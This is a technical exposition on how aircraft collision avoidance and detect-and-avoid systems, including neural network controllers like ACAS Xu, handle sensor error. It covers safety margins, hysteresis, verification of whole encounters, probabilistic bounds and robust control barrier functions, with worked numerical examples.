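| System and sensor | NMACs per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a strengthened advisory |
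|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, noisy | 70 | 20% | 10.7% |
| Averaging, perfect | 61 | 12% | 5.4% |
| TCAS, noisy | 143 | 50% | 1.2% |
| TCAS, perfect | 154 | 47% | 1.2% |

With noisy sensors, averaging halved the risk and more than halved the number of alerts, but it strengthened its advisories in nine times as many encounters. A variant that estimated the time to conflict more simply, from range and closing speed, had only 34 NMACs per million but alerted in 39% of encounters.

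In a second set of encounters, many of them head-on, the noisy sensor raised the rate from 1 NMAC per million encounters to 29, so the effect of noise does not average out. With a large bearing error, the system can misestimate the intruder's heading and fail to alert. The simulated sensors had no constant bias, so these results do not cover the errors that are hardest for a tracker to detect.

### A wider safety margin

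The system can also keep a single estimate and add a margin around the intruder. NASA's Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS) offers this to remote pilots. It is the reference implementation of the detect-and-avoid requirements set by RTCA, an aviation standards body.

DAIDALUS acts earlier than a collision avoidance system. It looks one to two minutes ahead and tries to keep aircraft "well clear" of each other, which in NASA's tests meant at least 2,200 ft apart horizontally or 450 ft vertically. A display marks the headings that would break this limit, and the pilot chooses another heading.

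#### How DAIDALUS sets the margin

In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle compute the margin from the tracker's estimate of its accuracy. For each aircraft, they find the direction in which the horizontal position is least certain, multiply the standard deviation in that direction by a tunable number, the z-score, and add the results for the two aircraft. If the standard deviations are 150 ft for the intruder and 20 ft for the ownship, a z-score of 2 gives a margin of 300 + 40 = 340 ft. Altitude, vertical speed and horizontal velocity have separate margins.

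Velocity errors cause errors in predicted position that grow with time. An error of 10 ft/s puts the prediction off by 600 ft after a minute, so a full velocity margin would cause many alerts for distant aircraft. DAIDALUS therefore uses a smaller z-score for horizontal velocity at long range and raises it as the aircraft approach.

Narkawicz and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that if the errors stay within the margins and both aircraft fly straight, the algorithm reports every loss of well clear that the true positions and velocities would produce. The proof covers a mathematical version of the algorithm, which they translated into code by hand.

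They also offer a version that predicts a violation only if its probability may exceed a chosen threshold. This version uses an inequality that holds for any error distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. To guarantee that at most 5% of errors fall beyond a one-sided limit, the limit must be √(1/0.05 − 1) ≈ 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.6 for a Gaussian.

#### The trade between safety and alerts

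In *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Abramson, Refai and colleagues tested the first version in simulation. They describe the margins as creating "phantom" intruders around the sensed one, so DAIDALUS combines the alerts and guidance for all of them.

Their radar model could detect aircraft up to 3 nautical miles away, with errors of 0.5 ± 1.0 degrees in azimuth and elevation and 15 ± 21 metres in range. At 3 nautical miles, a one-degree elevation error is a vertical error of 318 ft, about 70% of the 450 ft threshold. They simulated more than 80,000 encounters between drones slower than 110 knots and crewed aircraft slower than 170 knots, using projected drone missions and recorded traffic. A simulated pilot responded to the alerts only by turning.

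The severity of each loss of well clear ranges from 0% to 100%, where 100% is a mid-air collision. The main safety measure is the average severity when the pilot follows the guidance divided by the average when the pilot does nothing, so lower values are better. Without a margin for sensor error, this ratio was 16.2%, more than twice the value with perfect sensing. Adding a fixed margin that raised the horizontal threshold from 2,200 to 3,342 ft reduced it to 8.01%. Also raising the vertical threshold to 4,000 ft reduced it to 6.5%. The most cautious DAIDALUS settings did about as well.

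These cautious settings more than doubled the number of times the pilot had to evaluate, choose and carry out a manoeuvre. They also blocked every heading too early. DAIDALUS shows recovery guidance when no heading will keep the aircraft well clear, and Abramson and colleagues wanted that guidance to appear no more than 20 seconds before the loss of well clear. Only horizontal z-scores below 3 met that limit. A wider margin can therefore leave the pilot with no acceptable choice, much as a larger possible-state set can leave no advisory that every cell permits.

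To compare the settings, Abramson and colleagues combined severity, workload and early recovery guidance into one score, weighting severity ten times as heavily as each of the others. The best setting was a z-score of 2 for horizontal position and 0.4 for vertical position. They admit that the weights are subjective, but the best setting changed little over a wide range of weights. Fixed margins scored only slightly worse, so recomputing the margin in flight brought little benefit with this radar. A second set of nearly 200,000 encounters gave almost the same result.

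The best-scoring margins are too narrow for the theorem's assumption to hold reliably. If the errors are Gaussian and come almost entirely from the intruder's track, the altitude margin of 0.4 standard deviations covers only about 31% of errors, and the horizontal margin of two standard deviations in the least certain direction covers 86% to 95%. With these settings, the evidence for safety comes from the simulations, not the proof.

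### Rapid switching near a boundary

Whichever option the designer chooses, the estimate moves a little every second, so the advisory can keep changing near a boundary. In the example, weak left passes the run-time test only up to an estimate of 4,400 ft. If a slowly closing intruder produces estimates of 4,410, 4,390, 4,405 and 4,380 ft, the advisory alternates between strong left and weak left. Alternating between left and right is worse because the turns cancel out, as in the HorizontalCAS study.

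Hysteresis limits repeated advisory changes by using different thresholds for the two directions of change. For example, the system can switch to strong left when the estimate rises above 4,400 ft and return to weak left only when it falls below 4,300 ft. If the intruder stays at 4,400 ft and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 50 ft, the advisory changes about 30 times a minute with a single threshold and fewer than three times a minute with two.

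The gap between the thresholds must be on the safe side. The system can safely hold strong left because both cells permit it. Holding weak left until the estimate reaches 4,500 ft would prevent just as much switching, but the intruder may already be in D, which does not permit weak left. The system should therefore apply the run-time test every second to the advisory it is about to issue, including one it is holding.

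Timing rules also offer protection. The detect-and-avoid standards require an alert to last at least four seconds unless a more serious one replaces it. They also suggest waiting until an alert has appeared in a minimum number of recent cycles. At one cycle per second, requiring an alert in three of the last five cycles delays the first alert by at least two seconds, during which aircraft closing at 852 ft/s come about 1,700 ft closer. Abramson and colleagues note that these rules cannot suppress gradual changes caused by slow tracker errors or a manoeuvring aircraft. They consider it more reliable to penalise changes to the guidance, as ACAS X does.

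Such a cost creates hysteresis automatically. In the first averaging example, the system prefers strong left once the weight on D exceeds 35%. If changing the advisory costs 5, the system switches from weak to strong left only when the weight rises above 41%, and switches back only when it falls below 29%. In Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos' traffic simulations, even with costs for strengthening and reversing advisories, sensor noise raised the average number of advisory changes per encounter from 0.18 to 0.32, compared with 0.66 for TCAS.

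The switching cost delays changes in both directions, unlike the two distance thresholds. As the weight on D rises from 35% to 41%, the system keeps advising weak left, even though strong left has the lower average cost before the switching cost is added.

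## From single checks to a safe encounter

If a run-time condition passes, the advisory is permitted for the true state at that moment. An encounter lasts for many checks, and whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the combined effect of the advisories.

### How permitted advisories can end in a collision

Suppose the ownship flies at 700 ft/s and an intruder approaches head-on along the same line at 600 ft/s. A strong left turn takes about 5.2 seconds to move the ownship far enough aside to avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so it must begin while the intruder is at least 6,800 ft away. Suppose also that the specification permits any advisory that avoids an NMAC for the next second. At 7,000 ft, it permits "clear of conflict". One second later the range is 5,700 ft, and no advisory can prevent the NMAC, because even an immediate strong turn leaves only about 350 ft between the aircraft.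 The NMAC is therefore unavoidable even though every advisory met the specification.

The "safeable" rule that Julian and colleagues used for VerticalCAS avoids this mistake, because it permits an advisory only if a stronger or reversed one issued a second later can still prevent a collision. But the network may not issue that later advisory, and sensor error may leave no advisory that is permitted in every touched cell.

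Errors in successive estimates can also make the controller reverse direction, so that left and right turns cancel out. The HorizontalCAS proof failed because of such reversals when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for sensor error.

### Following every possible encounter

A proof about whole encounters must track every possible true state at once. The procedure below keeps a list of pairs (*R*, *a*), where *R* is a set of true states and *a* is the previous advisory.

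1. Form the set of possible estimates, *R* ⊕ *E*.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the network for *a* gives anywhere in this set.
3. For each such advisory *a*′, keep the states in *R* from which some error in *E* could have triggered it. Keeping all of *R* is also sound, but less precise.
4. Advance these states by one second under *a*′, and check whether any of them reaches an NMAC on the way.
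5. Store the resulting set with *a*′ as its previous advisory, and repeat until the aircraft have separated.

If *F*(*x*, *a*) is the state one second after the system issues advisory *a* in state *x*, each step computes

*R*ₜ₊₁ = { *F*(*x*, *N*(*x* + *e*)) : *x* ∈ *R*ₜ, *e* ∈ *E* }.

Here *N* is the network that the previous advisory selects. An intruder that may manoeuvre adds further possible next states.

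The procedure allows any error in *E* at every step, so it covers every sequence of such errors, including a constant bias and an error that alternates from side to side. The designer therefore doesn't need to model how errors are correlated. However, the proof may fail because of a sequence that real sensors would almost never produce.

Step 4 has to cover the time between checks. At a closing speed of 1,300 ft/s, an intruder crosses the 1,000 ft wide NMAC zone in under 0.8 seconds, so it can enter and leave between two checks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) therefore computes the states the aircraft can reach at every instant. It also accounts for computing time, since the controller reads the state at the start of one period and its command takes effect at the start of the next. In the head-on example, the aircraft close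 another 1,300 ft during that delay. However, the paper's controller reads the exact state, which amounts to setting *E* to zero error.

The number of sets can grow quickly. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, gives an example in which each set can trigger two advisories. If the analysis combines every set with every advisory found so far, it has 781,250 sets after ten steps. If it combines each set only with the advisories that set can trigger, it has 512. Sensor error adds branches because *R* ⊕ *E* crosses more decision boundaries than *R*.

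### What an inductive invariant adds

Following the aircraft for 20 seconds proves that they are safe for 20 seconds. An inductive invariant removes the time limit. It is a set *I* of pairs, each a true state and a previous advisory, that meets these conditions:

- *I* contains every pair in which an encounter can begin.
- *I* contains no NMAC.
- From any pair in *I*, and for any error in *E*, the pair one second later is also in *I*, with no NMAC in between.

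The aircraft start in *I* and each step keeps them there, so they never have an NMAC.

The head-on example has a simple invariant if only the range is uncertain, by up to 100 ft. Suppose the system flies straight while the estimated range is at least 8,200 ft, starts a strong left turn when the estimate is lower, and holds the turn until the aircraft have passed. The invariant *I* contains every state in straight flight at a true range of at least 6,800 ft, and every state that a strong left turn started from one of those states can reach.

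If the estimate is 8,200 ft or more, the true range is at least 8,100 ft, and a second later it is at least 6,800 ft. If the estimate is lower, the turn starts immediately, from a range that *I* guarantees is sufficient. Once the turn has begun, the system uses its record of the previous advisory instead of the range, so sensor error cannot reverse the turn.

An invariant also gives the right specification for the run-time condition. The designer permits an advisory in a cell only if it keeps every state in the cell inside *I* for the next second. If the advisory passes this condition every second, the aircraft stay in *I*. Any fallback must also keep them in *I*.

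### Collisions with perfect sensing

Bak and Tran ran the analysis backwards on the 45 early ACAS Xu networks. They divided all possible NMACs into small sets and computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on. If a path reached a range above 60,760 ft, where the system is inactive, the search had found a collision scenario. If every path ran out of possible earlier states before reaching that range, the system was safe.

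They changed the system to round each state to one fixed value per cell before running the network, which avoids the need for a verifier because a single evaluation gives the advisory for the whole cell. With cells 500 ft wide in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading, they had 1,267,200 sets of NMACs to check. They found a collision within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision from the same starting point.

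In one of these encounters, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. A system can reduce the total number of NMACs in simulated traffic and still cause new ones.

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With cells of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. The proof failed again between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and they found a collision with the original networks in control at 964.1 ft/s.

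Random testing would probably have missed that case. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 17 collisions each in level flight, but only 0.07 when the aircraft were closing vertically, as in the 964.1 ft/s case. In all the simulations with vertical closure, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 ft/s.

All these results assume exact sensing, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. Sensor error therefore plays no part in the collisions, which makes them strong evidence against the networks. The proof of safety is weaker than it appears, because the analysis checks for NMACs only once a second.

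### Whether rounding can stand in for sensor error

The proof for fast ownships does not cover every sensor with errors of up to 125 ft, even though rounding to 250 ft cells can itself move a position by half a cell, or 125 ft, in each coordinate.

Suppose the intruder is 4,740 ft ahead, in a cell that runs from 4,500 to 4,750 ft. The rounded system gives the network the middle of the cell, 4,625 ft. A sensor with an error of up to 125 ft could report anything from 4,615 to 4,865 ft. If the system rounds that report, the network receives either 4,625 or 4,875 ft, and the proof doesn't cover 4,875 ft for this intruder. A guarantee about sensors must hold for every error within the bound, but rounding the true state produces only one error for each state.

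In a collision of the rounded system, every input lies within half a cell of the true state, so a sensor with errors of that size could give the original network the same inputs and cause the same collision. A real sensor might never make those errors in that order, though.

The backward search could cover real sensor error if it kept an earlier state whenever any estimate of that state rounds to an input that gives the required advisory. With position errors of up to half a cell, the estimate can fall in the true state's cell or one next to it, so the search would have to test nine cells instead of one. If both speeds and the heading can also be wrong by half a cell, it would have to test 3⁵ = 243 cells. More paths would survive the search, so the proof for fast ownships might fail.

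### Uncertainty about where the encounter starts

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used forward analysis to prove ten encounters safe for the five networks that apply when both aircraft are at the same altitude. In each encounter, the ownship can start anywhere in a box that extends ±5,000 ft along one axis and ±200 ft along the other. The verification tools nnenum and NNV both confirmed that every start is safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took about 39 hours.

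The box is far larger than any sensor error discussed so far, but it represents the designer's uncertainty about where the encounter will begin. In the proof, the networks receive the exact state at every step. The proof therefore covers every *x*₀ in the box with *e* = 0, whereas a proof about sensors must also cover every sequence of errors *e*₀, *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on.

In one of the ten encounters, the ownship overtakes a slower aircraft. If it starts more than about 2,000 ft to the left of the centre of the box, it passes on the left; otherwise it passes on the right. An ownship near this dividing line is safe on either side if sensing is exact, but noisy estimates might make it switch sides, which the proof does not cover.

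Across 1,000 simulations of each of the ten encounters, the tools' predicted positions differed by less than a foot in eight. In the other two, the tools gave different advisories at one step. In one of these, a faster intruder approached from behind, and the ownship's predicted sideways position then differed by 243 ft on average and by about 1,100 ft at most, though both paths were safe. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the tools solve or represent the equations of motion caused the disagreement. A sensor error just as small could presumably have the same effect near a decision boundary.

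These ten proofs are consistent with the collisions that Bak and Tran found. The encounters, each with fixed speeds, cover a small part of the possible starting conditions, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues update the advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

### A study with an explicit sensor model

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues model sensor noise as a Gaussian error in the ownship's measurement of the intruder's position. They combine nnenum, which finds the possible advisories, with Verse, a software library that computes where the aircraft can go next.

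They tested two encounters, with the ownship starting anywhere along a 2,000 ft line. In the first, the ownship flew at 148 ft/s and the intruder at 579 ft/s. None of the ownship's possible paths over 96 seconds met the intruder's path, so they judged the encounter safe. In the second, with speeds of 690 and 1,147 ft/s, about half of the sets of possible paths met the intruder's path.

This is weak evidence about sensor error. Puthumanaillam and colleagues call the mean and variance of the noise "arbitrarily chosen" and do not report them. Nor do they say where they cut off the Gaussian error, as an analysis based on sets must. Their formula for each step also applies the network to the set of true states, with no added error:

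*S*ₜ₊₁ = Verse(*S*ₜ, nnenum(*N*(*S*ₜ))).

To include sensor error, the inner set would have to be *S*ₜ ⊕ *E*.

The safety test also has gaps. Two paths can cross without a collision if the aircraft reach the crossing at different times, and paths that never cross can still bring the aircraft within 500 ft. Verse also estimates from simulations how far neighbouring paths can spread apart, so its results hold only with high probability.

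### Bounding the probability of a collision

All these proofs assume limits on what the intruder may do. If it can accelerate in several ways, some sequence of accelerations will often lead to a collision, and the system then counts as unsafe, however unlikely that sequence is. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, instead compute an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

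They studied VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents. In their model, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. The ownship responds to each advisory one second late, and 20% of the time it accelerates the wrong way. For each cell *c*, a verifier finds the set *A*(*c*) of advisories that the network can give there. The limit for the cell is then

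*p*(*c*) = max over *a* in *A*(*c*) of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · max over *c*′ in *C*ᵢ(*a*) of *p*(*c*′),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*, such as a particular pair of accelerations, and *C*ᵢ(*a*) contains the cells that the aircraft could then be in. Cells with an NMAC have *p* = 1. The formula treats acceleration as random but assumes the worst for everything else, including which advisory the network gives and where in the cell the state lies.

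Katz and colleagues reduced the resulting pessimism by splitting cells whose possible next cells had widely different limits. In a simplified version with the intruder descending at 90 ft/s, this lowered the limit 40 seconds before the aircraft meet from 1 (no guarantee) to 0.0305. In the full model, the probability of an NMAC from 40 seconds out is at most 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight with no advisory active, and at most 0.0605 from any starting state. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

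The 6% figure is an upper limit on the chance of an NMAC from the worst starting state, and simulations gave lower probabilities. It would be unacceptable if it were an average over flights.

The model leaves out sensor error. To include it, we can replace *A*(*c*) with *A*(*c* ⊕ *E*), the advisories that the network can give anywhere in the enlarged cell. Suppose the network always advises a climb in a certain cell, and the three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, lead to cells with limits of 0, 0.02 and 0.2. That cell's limit is then 0.046. If the enlarged cell also contains estimates for which the network advises a descent, and a descent has a limit of 0.43, the cell's limit rises to 0.43, however rare those estimates are. If *E* is a statistical bound, the designer must also add the probability that the error leaves *E* during the encounter.

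### Building the error bound into the controller

The methods so far analyse a finished network. Engineers use control barrier functions to design a controller that is safe from the start, and several versions of these functions allow for errors in the state estimate.

A barrier function *h* assigns a number to each state. The safe set contains the states where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, and *h* is zero at its edge. Suppose the state changes according to

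d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*,

where *u* is the control input. The rate of change of *h* then has two parts: *L*_f*h*(*x*), which comes from the system's own motion, and *L*_g*h*(*x*)*u*, which comes from the input. The function *h* is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, some input satisfies

*L*_f*h*(*x*) + *L*_g*h*(*x*)*u* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the state cannot leave.

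#### The robust inequality

A controller with only an estimate cannot evaluate this condition at the true state. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, evaluate it at the estimate and subtract a margin. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε, the input must satisfy

*L*_f*h*(*x̂*) + *L*_g*h*(*x̂*)*u* − (*a* + *b*|*u*|) ≥ −α(*h*(*x̂*)).

The margins *a* and *b* come from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change between states. The margin *a* is ε times the sum of the constants of *L*_f*h* and α(*h*), and *b* is ε times the constant of *L*_g*h*. Moving from *x̂* to the true state can lower the left side of the ordinary condition, relative to the right, by at most *a* + *b*|*u*|, so an input that satisfies the robust inequality also satisfies the ordinary one at the true state.

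For a one-dimensional case, let d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, *h*(*x*) = 1 − *x*² and α(*r*) = *r*. The safe set runs from −1 to 1, and without control the state drifts away from zero. Here *L*_f*h* = −2*x*² and *L*_g*h* = −2*x*, so the ordinary condition is

1 − 3*x*² − 2*xu* ≥ 0.

Within the safe set, the Lipschitz constants are 4 for *L*_f*h*, 2 for α(*h*) and 2 for *L*_g*h*. With an error of up to 0.1, *a* = (4 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2. The table gives the required input for an estimate of 0.8.

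| Condition | Required input |
|---|---|
| Ordinary condition, treating the estimate as exact | *u* ≤ −0.58 |
| Ordinary condition at every state from 0.7 to 0.9 | *u* ≤ −0.79 |
| Robust inequality | *u* ≤ −1.09 |

Treating the estimate as exact gives too weak a push if the true state is 0.9. The robust inequality requires a stronger push than necessary, because the Lipschitz constants describe the steepest change anywhere in the safe set.

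Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a Segway that had to stop before a line. In simulation, the estimated position was always 0.4 m behind the true one. A tracker cannot detect a constant bias like this, but a sound error bound covers it. The ordinary controller crossed the line after 3 seconds, while the robust one stayed behind it.

From some states, no input can keep the system safe. The Segway controller avoids these states by allowing only those from which a known backup controller would bring the Segway safely into a small region where it can stay. The strong left turn in the head-on example plays a role similar to the backup controller's.

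#### When the error is larger than expected

The robust inequality needs the error bound in advance, and it may have no solution if the bound is large. In the one-dimensional case with an estimate of zero, no input satisfies it once ε exceeds 1/6. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a margin that doesn't depend on the bound:

*L*_f*h*(*x*) + *L*_g*h*(*x*)*u* + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ γ₁|*L*_g*h*(*x*)| + γ₂|*L*_g*h*(*x*)|²,

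with γ₁ and γ₂ both positive. This is one example of a family of margins that they describe. The designer finds a continuous controller that satisfies the inequality at every true state, and then runs it on estimates.

They prove that there are two error thresholds if the safe set is bounded. If the error is no larger than the lower threshold, the state never leaves the original safe set. If the error is between the two thresholds, the state may leave that set, but it stays in an enlarged set where *h*(*x*) ≥ −ξ, and ξ depends on the size of the error. In both cases, a state that starts somewhat outside the guaranteed set moves back towards it.

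The proof treats an error in the state as an error in the input, because a controller that receives *x̂* applies a slightly different input from the one it would apply at *x*. Take γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 1 in the one-dimensional case. If the estimation error never changes the input by more than 0.5, the original set from −1 to 1 remains safe. If it can change the input by 0.9, the guarantee becomes

*h*(*x*) ≥ −(0.9 − 0.5)²/(4 × 1) = −0.04,

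so the state stays between about −1.02 and 1.02. For aircraft, an enlarged set would mean less than the required separation, so the designer would have to start with a stricter limit than 500 ft.

Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ do not always help. They can make the controller react so sharply to small changes in the estimate that the thresholds fall. In a simulation of a robot in a corridor, setting both to 2 kept the robot near the centre even when the error was small, so it hardly followed its intended route.

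#### Keeping a safe input available

With enough uncertainty, the possible states may require opposite inputs. In the one-dimensional case, suppose the estimate is zero and the error can be as large as 0.6. The ordinary condition requires *u* ≤ −0.07 if the true state is 0.6 and *u* ≥ 0.07 if it is −0.6, so no input satisfies both. Similarly, no advisory works when one touched cell permits only strong left and another permits only strong right.

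Existing methods can find an input that is safe for every state the system might be in, if such an input exists, but they do not stop the system from reaching a point where none exists. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) demonstrates this with a two-dimensional system that has to stay outside an ellipse, where each coordinate of the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5. From several starting points, a controller that always chose a safe input ended up where no safe input existed.

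They add a second barrier that keeps *L*_g*h* positive, so that a larger input increases *h* at every possible state. In the example, this confines the system to one side of a line through the ellipse, which determines the side on which it passes the obstacle. A large enough input then satisfies both barriers. In other systems the new barrier may need another, which is why they call the framework recursive.

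The extra barrier works here because both barriers require a push in the same direction. It would not help in the one-dimensional case, because confining the state to positive values adds a lower edge that requires an upward push, while the upper edge at 1 still requires a downward one.

### Why these results do not carry over to five advisories

The 2025 theorem assumes that the controller is continuous, so a small error in the estimate causes a small change in the input. In a collision avoidance network, however, an arbitrarily small error at the boundary between strong left and strong right can change the turn rate by 6 degrees per second. Treating that change as an input error would require a γ₁ of at least 6 degrees per second, twice the strongest turn available.

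The existence results also assume that the input can take any real value. If *u* in the one-dimensional case could only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, none of these values would satisfy the robust inequality for an estimate of 0.8, even though −1 is acceptable at every possible state.

The barrier conditions must hold continuously, but each advisory stays fixed for a second, during which the aircraft may come 1,300 ft closer. The barrier must also take the direction of flight into account. If *h* were only the current separation minus 500 ft, *L*_g*h* would be zero everywhere and the condition would not depend on the turn rate, because a turn changes the heading first and the separation only later.

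A version for discrete advisories can test the state one second ahead:

*h*(*F*(*x*, *a*)) ≥ 0 for every *x* in *S*(*x̂*).

In the head-on example, let *h* be the smallest separation that would result from starting a strong left turn now, minus 500 ft. *h* is zero at a range of 6,800 ft. With an estimate of 8,000 ft and an error of up to 100 ft, "clear of conflict" fails because the range could be 6,600 ft a second later, where *h* is negative. Strong left passes because continuing the turn achieves the same smallest separation as before. The system can test every advisory because there are at most five, but it needs a sound error set and a limit on how the intruder may move.
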